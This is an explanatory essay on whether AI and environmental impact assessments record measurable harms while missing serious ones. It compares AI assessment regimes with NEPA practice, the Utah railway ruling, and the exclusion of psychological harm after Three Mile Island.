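# Why AI impact assessments may record measurable harms and miss serious ones

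## What is an impact assessment, and which ones apply to AI?

An impact assessment is a structured, documented forecast of a proposal's effects, prepared to inform a decision about it. Governments began requiring them for dams, roads and power stations in the 1970s. Privacy regulators later adopted the method for databases, and companies adopted it for the human rights effects of their business. Over the past decade, lawmakers have applied it to artificial intelligence, where the proposal may be a program that ranks job applicants, a chatbot, or a large model that a developer wants to release.

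Critics have long complained that impact assessors favour effects they can measure. For a new road, they can record noise in decibels but have no unit for the loss of a village's social life. If assessors of AI work the same way, they could document error rates and data leaks in detail but miss behavioural and psychological harm (damage to mental health, judgement, skills, relationships or self-direction). Much of the evidence on whether they do comes from more than fifty years of environmental and privacy assessment.

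### The stages, on one road

Suppose a county wants to build a village bypass that will run past the primary school. (The figures are invented.) The first step is screening, in which a planning officer decides whether the road needs an assessment and how full it should be. A new road beside a school needs one, though resurfacing the old high street would not. In scoping, the officer and the county's consultants decide which effects, places, people and time spans to study. They settle on noise and air quality within 300 metres, newts in a nearby pond, and traffic over fifteen years. They then record the baseline, which is the existing conditions against which they will measure the road's effects. For example, a microphone on the school wall measures 52 decibels on an average weekday.

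For the prediction, an engineer feeds the expected traffic into an acoustic model, which gives 61 decibels. This is above the county's significance threshold of 60 decibels. A significance threshold is the size of effect above which an assessor must treat a harm as mattering to the decision. The consultants therefore propose mitigation, an earth bank that should bring the level down to 57. The councillors consider the document alongside the cost of the road and the wishes of the village, then make the decision. A year after the road opens, somebody puts the microphone back on the wall and compares the reading with the forecast. This stage is called follow-up.

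Noise gets through all eight stages because every stage has a tool for it. The bypass could also divert passing trade, so that the village shop closes and older residents lose the place where they used to meet. The officer may well write "community cohesion" on the scoping list, but nobody has a baseline for it, no model predicts it and no rule sets a threshold. By the time the councillors vote, it gets only a sentence near the back of the document.

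Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021) write in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* that an assessor can put a figure on a development's effect on a city's tax base far more easily than on its effect on a neighbourhood's feeling of community. They argue that the impacts in an assessment are always proxies, meaning measurable quantities that stand in for harms nobody measures directly. For example, the decibel level at a school's wall stands in for children being unable to hear the teacher. They warn that a proxy can gradually stop matching the harm people suffer. Citing Abby Kinchy's research on shale gas drilling, they add that the parties to an assessment can manipulate even the baseline.

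### From rivers to algorithms

Impact assessment dates from the US National Environmental Policy Act, in force from 1970, which requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before major actions that significantly affect the "quality of the human environment". Agencies also had to answer the public's comments. To show how far that duty grew, Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, cite a 2020 statement that reports replies to about 59,000 comments. They write that officials looked at effects piecemeal and that statements turned into justifications for projects. They add that effects on communities, which are harder to define than economic ones, tended to disappear under a joint "socio-economic" heading.

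In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), Reisman, Schultz and colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, view the same law more favourably. Although it has not solved environmental degradation, they note that it has been credited with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values and with informing the public. They draw on environmental, privacy and human rights practice to propose an algorithmic impact assessment, which examines a system that makes or informs decisions about people, such as decisions on hiring or benefits. A public agency would announce the system before buying it, invite comments and give outside researchers access to it. They contrast this with the data protection impact assessment, which EU law requires before high-risk processing of personal data but does not require organisations to make public.

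Impact assessments also differ in who receives them and when they are done. Watkins and colleagues compared environmental, fiscal, privacy, data protection and human rights assessments and found ten components in common, including a triggering event, an assessor, a method and a forum, meaning a body that receives the account and can demand changes. A company that commissions a human rights assessment receives the result itself and decides how to respond. With an environmental statement, the developer faces advocacy groups in a formal procedure. An assessment before launch leaves room to change the design, while one done after launch can catch effects that nobody foresaw, which its proponents consider the most important to find.

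### The regimes in late 2026

The same components can be used to compare the rules that now apply to AI. The table's fourth row covers frontier safety frameworks, which are rules a developer publishes for testing its most capable models for severe risks and responding to the results.

| Regime | Who assesses | What triggers it | Who reads it | Can it stop anything? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
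| Canada: algorithmic impact assessment | The federal department that uses the system | A system that makes or supports an administrative decision | The public, online | Indirectly: the score sets compulsory safeguards | In force since April 2019 |
| US federal agencies: AI impact assessment | The agency, with an in-house reviewer | "High-impact" AI, judged by its effect on rights or safety | The official who accepts the risk | Yes, but the agency can grant itself a waiver | Compliance deadline passed in April 2026 |
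| EU: fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance | First use of a listed high-risk system | The market surveillance authority | Not by itself: the authority gets notice of the results | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| California, New York and EU: frontier safety frameworks | The developer | A model or company above a size threshold | The public, state officials, the European Commission | States can fine; the Commission can also restrict a model's market access | California in force; New York from 1 January 2027; EU enforcement powers since August 2026 |
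| EU: platform risk assessment | The platform or search engine | A very large EU audience; yearly, and before risky new features | The Commission and independent auditors | The Commission can fine and order changes | In force |

Canada's scheme is the oldest. Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, lists the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and the employment and transport agencies among its users. The scheme covers decisions that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Staff answer 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* converts the answers into one of four impact levels. Higher levels have stricter requirements for peer review and human involvement.

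In April 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, told US federal agencies to complete an impact assessment before deploying AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. The assessment must cover expected benefits, data quality, costs, and effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. A reviewer who was not involved in developing the AI comments on the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. An agency must discontinue any use that falls short of OMB's minimum practices, though the agency's own chief AI officer can waive them.

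The deadline of 3 April 2026 tested that off switch, with mixed results, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Department of Energy relabelled two AI assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, as "not high-impact". The Department of Homeland Security, whose agents use a face-matching app on people they photograph, had posted no update. The Energy decision may be a fair reading of the rule, since an office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But because this screening decision exempted the assistants, the rule now gives assessors no reason to check whether months of relying on one affect an employee's own judgement.

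The table omits Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which required companies that use high-risk systems to assess those systems' impact, because the state has replaced it. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The new law relies on disclosure. Its requirements include consumer notices and explanations after an adverse outcome, but it eliminates impact assessments, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). It also eliminates companies' reports to the attorney general, according to the privacy group EPIC (2026).

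The EU kept its assessment requirement but delayed it. The amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review (2026). Under the final text from the Council of the European Union (2026), duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market when the relevant duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

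Under Article 27 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, the organisation that uses the system must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, the human oversight, and what happens if the risks materialise. Consultation is optional. Recital 96, an explanatory note to the Act, says these organisations "could" involve affected groups and outside experts. The article is also narrow in scope and does not cover a private company's companion chatbot, which offers users friendship or romance.

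The Omnibus lets deployers complete parts of this assessment by cross-referring to a data protection assessment, where that document already meets the obligation. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of European digital rights groups, predicts that some deployers will do little else. EDRi argues that most organisations focus on data security in their privacy assessments, while some harms come from automation or design and involve no personal data. Although the coalition opposed the whole amendment, and its prediction can't be checked against practice because the duty has not begun, the mechanism it describes is plausible.

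Unlike the others, the laws in the last two rows apply to companies of a certain size rather than to particular decisions about people. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules for the most capable models focus on severe outcomes such as mass casualties. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to consider, among other things, serious negative consequences for users' mental well-being. Under the Omnibus, that platform assessment is also the first step in examining any AI embedded in such a platform.

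### Hard to measure does not mean slight

Tractability and seriousness are separate scales. A harm is tractable if an assessor can define, measure and attribute it with available methods and data. It is serious if it is grave for individuals or large in total across a population, whether or not it is easy to measure.

A hiring program that rejects qualified women at twice the rate of equally qualified men does serious harm that is easy to measure, because the employer has the logs and a statistician can compare the rates in an afternoon. A library chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours does minor harm that is also easy to measure. Mild irritation at a bank's machine-written letter of condolence is minor too, but nobody could say how much of it the software caused. A companion chatbot that strengthens a lonely user's delusion over many months could wreck that user's life, but to establish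 this, an assessor would need the long record of conversations, some knowledge of the user's health beforehand, and a way to rule out other causes.

Harms from algorithmic systems are often diffuse in this way. Watkins and colleagues describe them as dispersed, difficult to anticipate, and sometimes produced by several separately managed systems. But a new questionnaire or access to a company's chat logs may quickly make an intractable harm tractable without changing how serious it is.

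### Three ways to miss a harm

An assessment can miss a serious harm because the harm was never in scope. Sometimes the law excludes it, as US law did with psychological harm after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Sometimes screening exempts the whole system, as at Oak Ridge, so none of its effects are studied.

A harm can also be in scope but not measured. Canada's questionnaire covers effects on the "health and well-being" of individuals and communities, but its instructions tell staff who do not know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. On a risk question, an unknown therefore gets the same score as the lowest-risk answer, so a harm that nobody has studied can lower the impact level and reduce the required safeguards.

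Finally, decision-makers can ignore a harm even after it has been measured. Watkins and colleagues point out that an assessment reduces the harms it identifies only if somebody acts on it. The US memorandum requires that the reviewer's concerns reach the official who accepts the risk, but it does not require the official to agree with them.

These failures call for different remedies. A wider legal definition brings an excluded harm into scope but doesn't provide a way to measure it, and better psychology doesn't help if the decision-maker is free to disregard the result. The failures can be hard to tell apart from the finished document, which may omit a harm whether the assessor didn't have to look for it or looked but had no way to measure it.

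### What would count as evidence

The thesis is that assessors' attention depends more on how easy a harm is to measure or prove than on how serious it is. Evidence for this would include legal tests that exclude a harm because it is hard to prove, templates that ask for numbers on some harms but only a sentence on others that are equally serious, and harms that enter assessments soon after someone invents a way to measure them, though their seriousness hasn't changed. The strongest evidence would be cases where people raised a harm beforehand, assessors left it out, and it later proved serious.

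Several findings would count against the claim that assessments miss serious harms because those harms are hard to measure. The neglected harms might turn out to be rare or small, in which case leaving them out was sensible. Assessors might handle unquantified harms competently through interviews and expert judgement. Or the omissions might have another cause. Watkins and colleagues treat the choice of impacts as a matter of social, economic and political power, and a company has reasons to avoid studying its product's effect on users' mental health even where a good questionnaire exists. Frontier frameworks already show that difficulty of measurement does not keep every harm out, since they concentrate on catastrophes that have not happened and so cannot be counted.

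It is hard to show that a harm is serious if nobody can measure it, so someone who believes that assessments miss serious harms could cite any gap in an assessment as confirmation. A fair test of that claim needs evidence from outside the assessment that a harm was serious, such as clinical records, court findings or later research. It also needs to account for what assessors could reasonably have known at the time.

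## How do environmental assessments decide which harms to study?

Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a US federal agency narrows the list of harms twice, at screening and at scoping, before anyone measures them. Most federal actions never reach serious scoping, because agencies assign them to the shortest form of review during screening.

### Three levels of review

The lightest level of review is the categorical exclusion. An agency lists types of action that it has found normally have no significant effect on the environment, and an action on the list needs no further study. The middle level is a short environmental assessment, which the agency writes when it expects no significant effect or isn't sure. If the assessment finds no significant effect, the agency issues a "finding of no significant impact" and the review ends. An agency must prepare a full environmental impact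 statement only when it can reasonably foresee a significant effect.

Nobody has a complete count of these reviews. The largest public collection of NEPA documents covers about 60,000 reviews. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026), written for the Clean Air Task Force, a non-profit that promotes low-emission energy, analyses the energy-related ones. Arnold, Dockry and Scott studied 33,976 decisions using the US Forest Service's tracking system. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, has published older estimates for the whole government.

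| Level of review | Energy-related actions, mostly 2000–2025 (Zapatka and Landau) | Forest Service, 2005–2018 (Arnold and colleagues) | Whole government, older estimate (Manhattan Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | 91% | 82.3% | About 95% |
| Environmental assessment | 9%, together with full statements | About 16% (the remainder) | About 4% |
| Full impact statement | See above | 1.9% | Under 1% |

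A high share of exclusions does not prove neglect. Many cover administrative tasks or research grants, and Zapatka and Landau found that solar projects with more generating capacity tended to get fuller reviews. But they point out that their data show only which label an agency chose, not whether it was appropriate. Congress sometimes makes the choice itself by writing exclusions into law. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Categorical Exclusions Under the National Environmental Policy Act* includes an inventory of these that is about thirty pages long.

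The kind of harm matters at this stage as well as its size. According to Dougherty (1983), in *The Application of NEPA to Agency Actions Affecting Human Health*, courts had settled by the early 1980s on a rule that social and economic effects could not trigger a full statement on their own. If some other effect triggered one, the agency had to cover the social and economic effects too. Under this rule, the closure of the village shop in the invented bypass example would get full study only if the county already had to write a statement because of noise, dirty air or the newts.

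### Staying below the threshold

A developer who wants to avoid a full statement can divide the project. Suppose the county reviews its bypass as two separate stretches, each of which would bring 58 decibels of noise to the school, below the threshold of 60. Decibels are logarithmic, so the two stretches together would bring 61, which is over the threshold.

In regulations issued in 1978, the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House body, told agencies not to avoid a finding of significance by breaking an action into small parts. An agency can also write one "programmatic" review of a whole plan before it examines individual sites. Among 1,326 of the fuller reviews of low-carbon energy projects, Zapatka and Landau found only 161 that were programmatic or built on a programmatic review.

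If the county promises the earth bank in its plans from the start, the predicted noise at the school falls from 61 decibels to 57, and the agency can stop at the short assessment with what lawyers call a mitigated finding of no significant impact. This benefits the school, because the threshold has given the county a reason to protect it. But the bank also removes the only effect that would have required a full statement, so nobody has to study the effects on the shop in any depth.

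The finding also holds only if the promised mitigation works. *Integrating Human Health into Environmental Impact Assessment* (Bhatia and Wernham, 2008) reports that scholars and practitioners surveyed 25 years after NEPA became law said it needed, among other improvements, better monitoring of impacts and of whether mitigation works.

### How health dropped out of scope

Human health is a useful test of scoping because nobody disputes that it matters, and NEPA names the "health and welfare of man" among its purposes. Steinemann (2000), in *Rethinking human health impact assessment*, examined 42 US impact statements and found that more than half did not mention health impacts. Those that analysed health did so narrowly, estimating the cancer risk from a single substance over a single generation. They left out other illnesses and causes of death, cumulative effects, and effects on later generations.

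Toxicologists have a standard calculation for cancer risk but not for those other effects. An assessor multiplies the expected dose of a chemical by a published figure for its potency to estimate the risk, such as one extra cancer per 100,000 people.

Steinemann's sample is small, given that agencies issued 1,125 full statements between 2008 and 2012 alone. The count also doesn't show how many of the statements that didn't mention health were for projects with serious health effects. Bhatia and Wernham also describe health coverage as rare and narrow, but they cite the figures from the 42 statements, so their paper is not a second count. A separate review of 39 statements, in *Generic health impact prediction and assessment methodology for environmental impact studies*, was less critical, finding that health typically received inadequate attention but was not completely ignored.

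Later evidence from abroad is similar, though the samples are even smaller. *Inclusion of Health in Environmental Impact Assessment of Major Transport Infrastructure Projects* compared the assessments for two metro lines and two expressways in Vietnam with best practice. All four included too little information about the existing health of affected communities and how harm would affect vulnerable groups. Two contained no health data or evidence.

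Bhatia and Wernham blame the neglect of health effects in US assessments largely on who writes them. Environmental agencies developed the practice, and the staff and consultants who wrote the statements mostly lacked health expertise. They rarely asked health departments for help, and at the time they had no official guidance on which health effects to cover or how. They often took compliance with pollution law to mean that a project was safe. One California court rejected assessments that predicted more air pollution but did not analyse its effects on people's breathing, saying that readers "would have no idea of the health consequences".

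This complicates the claim that assessors leave out what they cannot measure. An epidemiologist could have used the same pollution figures to estimate extra asthma attacks, so the harm was measurable, though not by the people writing the document. Adding health specialists may not remove the preference for numbers. Bhatia and Wernham report that in Australia, where officials have built health assessment into environmental assessment, the combined version tends to favour quantitative methods, which may limit its scope.

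The European Union's directive on environmental impact assessment lists the factors that an assessment must address: population and human health, biodiversity, land, soil, water, air, climate, material assets, cultural heritage and landscape. The American regulations also named health, but as one item in a definition of "effects", and agencies had more freedom to decide what to study. In 2011 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, were still urging agencies not to limit themselves arbitrarily to the most obvious health effects, such as those from emissions.

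The European directive's list of required topics seems to ensure that assessments cover health, but an assessor can still fill the health section with effects that the noise and air-quality models already estimate. *Analysis of Health in Environmental Assessments*, a literature review and survey focused on Denmark, found that assessors did consider health, but mostly through environmental factors. *Lessons from an International Initiative to Set and Share Good Practice* discusses questions that the directive leaves open, including how to define human health and when an effect on it is "likely" and "significant".

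### Grave harms with unknown odds

CEQ's 1978 regulations had a rule for very grave harms whose likelihood was unknown. If an agency lacked information essential to its choice, and could not get it at a reasonable cost or with existing science, it had to write a "worst case analysis" that described the worst that might happen and indicated how probable it was. Missing information therefore added to the agency's work, whereas on Canada's AI questionnaire it can lower the score.

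According to *Using AI in NEPA Review* (Saren, 2025), CEQ replaced the rule in 1986 to prevent unnecessary speculation. The new version required agencies to disclose what information was missing and to assess the significant effects they could reasonably foresee. Those could include low-probability catastrophes if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis.

The Supreme Court accepted the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service had approved a ski resort in Washington State without knowing how badly it would affect a herd of mule deer. An appeals court wanted a worst-case analysis and a complete plan for mitigating the damage. The Supreme Court held that NEPA required neither.

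Supporters of repeal argued that the old rule had no limit, because an opponent could always imagine a worse accident than the one an assessor described and sue over its absence. They also argued that pages about remote disasters could distract officials from more likely harms. But a test of credible evidence depends on somebody having done the research, so an agency can leave out a hazard because nobody has studied it.

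The first argument is strong against chains of imagined accidents but weaker in a case like Methow Valley, where the deer existed, the resort was planned and only the size of the effect was in doubt. The 1986 rule at least required the agency to admit what it did not know.

That duty is no longer in any government-wide rule. In 2025 CEQ rescinded its NEPA regulations, including the ban on splitting projects and the definition that named health. *NEPA Without CEQ* (Behimer and Courchesne, 2026) examines this change together with the 2025 Supreme Court ruling. Agencies now rely on their own procedures, court precedent and the statute. Since Congress amended it in 2023, the statute has required agencies to consider "reasonably foreseeable" effects and use reliable data, but it does not mention worst cases.

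### Shorter documents

The 2023 amendments also set limits on length and time. A full statement can be up to 150 pages, or 300 if the project is extraordinarily complex, and the agency normally has two years to finish it. A short assessment can be up to 75 pages and take up to one year. According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 (FRA)*, companies can write their own assessments under an agency's supervision, and agencies can use each other's categorical exclusions.

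Supporters of faster review had a reasonable argument. Saren notes that CEQ predicted in 1981 that agencies could finish most full statements within 12 months, but by the late 2010s the average was 4.5 years. A long statement also didn't show that an agency had examined the most serious effects, since agencies often wrote at great length to protect themselves from lawsuits.

So far the page limits have had a modest effect. Zapatka and Landau found that energy-related statements shrank from an average of 317 pages to 269, not counting appendices, and that 35% of them still exceeded 300. They did not study quality, so their figures cannot show which effects agencies cut to save space.

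The Trump administration has gone further for favoured industries. The White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026) lists executive orders to speed up federal permits for data centres, remove NEPA barriers to home building, and eliminate or speed up environmental reviews for space launches.

### The Utah railway

The U.S. Supreme Court gave agencies still more freedom over scope in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition et al. v. Eagle County, Colorado, et al.* (2025). Seven counties in Utah wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil from the Uinta Basin to the national rail network. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, studied the line's effects on wetlands, wildlife and air. It noted that the railway would lead to more drilling in the basin and more refining on the Gulf Coast but did not fully analyse either, and it approved the line in 2021. An appeals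 court threw out the approval, partly because of these gaps.

All eight justices who took part voted to reverse that decision. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, held that an agency need not study the effects of a separate project, even if it can foresee that its own decision will lead to that project. NEPA can still cover run-off that harms fish many miles downstream, because the run-off comes from the project itself, but it does not cover a housing development that somebody may build beside a new highway.

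Kavanaugh relied partly on NEPA's text, which refers to the "proposed action". The Board also had no power over oil wells or refineries, so studying them would not have helped it make any decision it was entitled to make. On policy, he blamed intrusive judges for delays, higher costs and ever longer statements, and noted that opponents have used NEPA even against wind and solar farms. Courts must now give agencies "substantial deference" on scope and detail. Even if a statement is deficient, a court need not cancel the project unless there is reason to think a fuller one might have changed the agency's decision.

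Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues reached the same result on narrower grounds. A railway must carry any lawful cargo on reasonable request, and the Board could not lawfully refuse a licence because of what others would do with the oil. On this view, an agency with wider powers would have to study more harms.

The Board left these effects out mainly for legal reasons, though it also called the effects of future drilling speculative. It had forecast how many wells the railway might add and estimated that the extra oil could produce between 0.04% and 0.1% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Sotomayor points out that Sweden and Ireland each produce about 0.1%. In this case the Board excluded a large and at least partly measurable harm because it fell under someone else's jurisdiction, which is a different failure from the one that critics of measurement describe.

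Supporters of the ruling see it as overdue. Schiff and Yates, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, argue that some lower courts had turned a duty to write a report into a tool for defeating projects. The House Natural Resources Committee (2025) put the average length of a lawsuit over a full statement at 4.2 years. In reply, Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) cites research that opponents took only one in 450 NEPA decisions to court between 2001 and 2013, and that agencies win most cases. Both sets of figures can be right, because most NEPA decisions are exclusions that few people would bother to challenge. The one-in-450 rate therefore probably understates the risk of a lawsuit for a large railway or pipeline.

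Critics disagree about how much the ruling changed. The environmental law group Earthjustice said in *Supreme Court Limits Scope of Nation's Bedrock Environmental Law* that the Court had "severely limited" the act. According to the Columbia analysis, the decision is narrower because it rests on the Board's unusually weak powers. The Bureau of Land Management, for instance, must weigh the public's long-term interests when it leases land for drilling, so on this reading it would still have to consider the emissions from burning the oil.

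The 2025 ruling may also make it easier for an agency to defend treating two halves of a scheme as separate projects. The Court acknowledged a "gray area" where two developments are close in time and place, such as a ski resort and the houses next door, and told judges to accept any reasonable line the agency draws.

The Court based its test of how closely a project must be connected to a harm partly on *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), a case about the psychological distress of people living near Three Mile Island.

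## Why was psychological harm excluded after Three Mile Island?

Seven years before the accident, in a dispute over a jail, US judges had already doubted that distress belonged in an impact assessment. The General Services Administration, which builds federal buildings, planned a detention centre for about 449 people in lower Manhattan, 100 to 150 feet from two large apartment buildings. It concluded in a short memorandum that the jail did not need a full impact statement. Local residents and businesses sued, and an appeals court found that the memorandum was not detailed enough. The agency then wrote a 25-page assessment covering traffic, noise, sewage and architecture. It reached the same conclusion, and its opponents went back to court.

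In *Hanly v. Kleindienst* (1972), the Second Circuit appeals court attributed most of the opposition to a jail to "psychological distaste" for living near one. The judges doubted that psychological effects could count, "since they do not lend themselves to measurement". In a footnote, they contrasted these effects with noise and crime, which can be measured using decibels and statistics.

The judges did not rule on this doubt. They wrote that they "need not decide that issue" because a larger jail already stood within three blocks of the apartments and the city had zoned the area for prisons. They sent the case back so that the agency could examine the risk of crime. They also faulted the agency under a part of NEPA that requires agencies to develop methods for giving "presently unquantified" environmental values appropriate consideration. From then on, an agency had to notify the public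 and accept evidence before deciding that a project needed no full statement.

Chief Judge Henry Friendly dissented. He saw no ground for his colleagues' doubt about psychological effects, and could not believe they would have it if the jail were being built at Park Avenue and East 72nd Street, one of the richest parts of Manhattan.

### The residents' claim

On 28 March 1979 the Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg in Pennsylvania, had the worst nuclear accident in American history. No dangerous radiation escaped, but the governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, and many other residents left. Unit 1, a similar reactor on the same site, was already shut for refuelling. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the owner, Metropolitan Edison, to keep it shut until the agency had decided whether it was safe.

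The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, known as the Kemeny Commission, set up a task group to study the mental health of the public and the plant's workers. In October 1979 the commission reported that the accident's "major health effect" appeared to have been on the mental health of both groups. The NRC therefore had an official finding of psychological harm before it decided whether to study that harm further.

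People Against Nuclear Energy (PANE), an association of local residents, opposed running either reactor. According to the appeals court ruling, *People Against Nuclear Energy v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (D.C. Cir. 1982), PANE claimed that the accident had left people with intense anxiety and fear, along with rashes, worsened ulcers and muscular problems. PANE said that restarting Unit 1 would aggravate these conditions and keep people from recovering. It also claimed that the restart would damage the surrounding towns, because residents had lost confidence in local institutions and newcomers would stay away. It asked the NRC to hear evidence on both claims before deciding on the restart.

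### Did the regulator refuse because distress was hard to quantify?

*Psychological distress as a factor in environmental impact assessment* (1995) reports that the NRC rejected the residents' complaints because distress is hard to quantify. The commissioners' opinions only partly support this explanation.

The NRC first asked a three-member licensing board whether to consider psychological harm, and the board recommended hearing the evidence. It considered psychological stress "sufficiently quantifiable" and thought an exact number unnecessary (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1980). The agency already judged the appearance of power plants without exact numbers. Its staff had found a proposed plant in Greene County, New York, unacceptable on aesthetic grounds, and the NRC had made another company reroute power lines partly to protect a view. The board wanted to use the evidence to find ways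 of reducing fear, such as radiation monitors that residents could see.

Four commissioners split evenly in a December 1980 vote, so the board could not hear evidence of psychological harm. A fifth commissioner, Nunzio Palladino, broke the tie in September 1981 by voting to exclude it.

| Commissioner | Hear the evidence? | Main reasons | What the commissioner wrote about measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
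| John Ahearne | No | A licensing case is the wrong forum; the best remedy for fear is a safe plant | Nothing |
| Joseph Hendrie | No | Congress gave the agency a technical job; fears may be irrational; the agency lacks expertise | Courts mostly find such effects "too intangible and unquantifiable" |
| Victor Gilinsky | Yes | The licensing board and the state of Pennsylvania both asked for it | Nothing |
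| Peter Bradford | Yes | No other agency could act on stress when licensing the restart | The stress was "partially quantifiable", and courts often put a dollar value on similar claims |
| Nunzio Palladino | No | Gave none | Nothing |

Only one of the three commissioners in the majority raised measurement, and it was one of several arguments he gave. Hendrie quoted the judges' doubt in *Hanly* but not the sentence in which they left the question open. The measurement argument became more prominent after PANE sued, when the NRC's lawyers told the appeals court that NEPA did not cover distress because it was not readily quantifiable.

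The NRC had also covered psychological stress in its draft impact statement on the clean-up of Unit 2, and in September 1980 the psychology department of New York University (1980) wrote to commend the agency for doing so. Three months later, half the commissioners voted to exclude stress from the hearing on Unit 1.

### The appeals court rules for the residents

The D.C. Circuit ruled for PANE by two votes to one. Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that NEPA covers effects on health, that psychological health is part of health, and that the NRC therefore had to consider it. On measurement, he wrote that the law does not authorise agencies "to deal with intangible factors by ignoring them". He distinguished the earlier cases about jails and public housing because neighbours in those cases had mostly objected to the people who would move in, whereas PANE alleged a medically recognised illness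 after a traumatic accident.

The order required the NRC only to decide whether it had significant new information about psychological health. If it did, it would have to write a supplementary impact statement, which would also cover the effects on the towns.

Judge Malcolm Wilkey, dissenting, quoted *Hanly*'s footnote about "measuring rods" as the Second Circuit's "finding", though that court had not decided the point. His better argument was that even if psychologists could measure the damage the accident had done, the NRC would have to forecast how much more the restart would add and how much any reassuring measure would take away. He also thought the majority had drawn an arbitrary line, since a person who lives near a prison may be just as ill from fear after a violent escape.

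Wilkey warned that opponents of nuclear power would raise the issue of stress everywhere, and listed four other proceedings in which they had already done so. In one, a student group at the University of North Carolina complained that stress from a nearby plant would distract its members from their studies.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission soon limited the ruling. *Consideration of Psychological Stress Issues* (1982) told the agency's licensing boards to hear a stress claim only if the anxiety followed a trauma, came with physical effects and arose from fear of a recurring catastrophe. It added that only the Three Mile Island accident had been serious enough to qualify.

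### The Supreme Court's five arguments

In April 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the appeals court. All the parties accepted that psychological health could count under NEPA, and Justice William Brennan wrote separately that there could be "no doubt" about it. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the Court, gave five reasons for ruling out the residents' distress, none of which was that it couldn't be measured.

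Psychological harm was excluded mainly because Rehnquist held that NEPA covers a harm only if it has a "reasonably close causal relationship" to a change in the physical environment. He imagined a health department that sets such strict standards for hospitals that some close, and patients who cannot get care become seriously ill. The department would not have to write an impact statement about that harm, however terrible, because it is not an environmental effect.

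NEPA needs some limit of this kind, or it would apply to nearly every government decision. It is hard to decide where to set that limit, which Rehnquist said depends on the policies behind the law. Christofeno (1985), in *Psychological Distress Under NEPA*, points out that psychological effects resemble social and economic effects because they reach people through perception, but resemble other health effects in the damage they do. Courts had usually held that health effects could trigger an environmental impact statement and that social and economic effects could not, so the outcome depended largely on which comparison a judge found more convincing.

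Rehnquist next argued that risk makes the causal chain from the restart to the residents' distress too long. A risk, he wrote, is "by definition, unrealized in the physical world". The restart would release some low-level radiation, fog from the cooling towers and warm water into the river, all of which the NRC had studied. But the distress required two more links, a risk of another accident and the residents' perception of that risk.

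The least convincing step is excluding the harm because the risk of an accident was unrealised. The NRC also studied the effects of possible accidents, which were unrealised too. Rehnquist called studying those effects "an entirely different case". As a result, an assessor could cover injuries from an accident that would probably never happen but leave out illness caused by fear of it, which might begin on the day of the restart.

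The distinction is defensible because engineers can estimate the chance of an accident from the plant's design, while fear depends on what people believe. PANE's members thought another accident was much more likely than the NRC did. Wilkey worried that a group could stop a project by stirring up enough "hysteria". Counting only diagnosable illness would exclude ordinary worry, but it would not fully answer Wilkey's concern, because a false rumour can make people ill.

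Third, Rehnquist argued that agencies would have to develop psychiatric expertise and might have too few resources left to protect the physical environment. In this one case the burden looks manageable. Bradford had called the issue a small part of a single proceeding, and in February 1982 the NRC had already brought eleven experts to the MITRE Corporation for a two-day workshop on stress and the restart. Across the whole licensing system the burden could have been much larger, as the student group's complaint suggests. But the NRC's 1982 policy already provided a way to reject most such claims while keeping the one that followed a real accident.

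Rehnquist also thought it would be "extraordinarily difficult" for agencies to tell genuine psychological damage from distress at losing a political argument. Anybody who dislikes a project may feel anxious about it, and he did not think Congress had meant NEPA to be a general forum for policy objections. Of the five arguments, this one comes closest to the doubt in *Hanly*. An assessor can use a questionnaire to measure the anxiety of people near the plant, but can't easily tell whether it comes from the reactor or from anger that officials overruled them. Wright dealt with this by requiring medical evidence, which separates illness from annoyance but does not always identify the cause.

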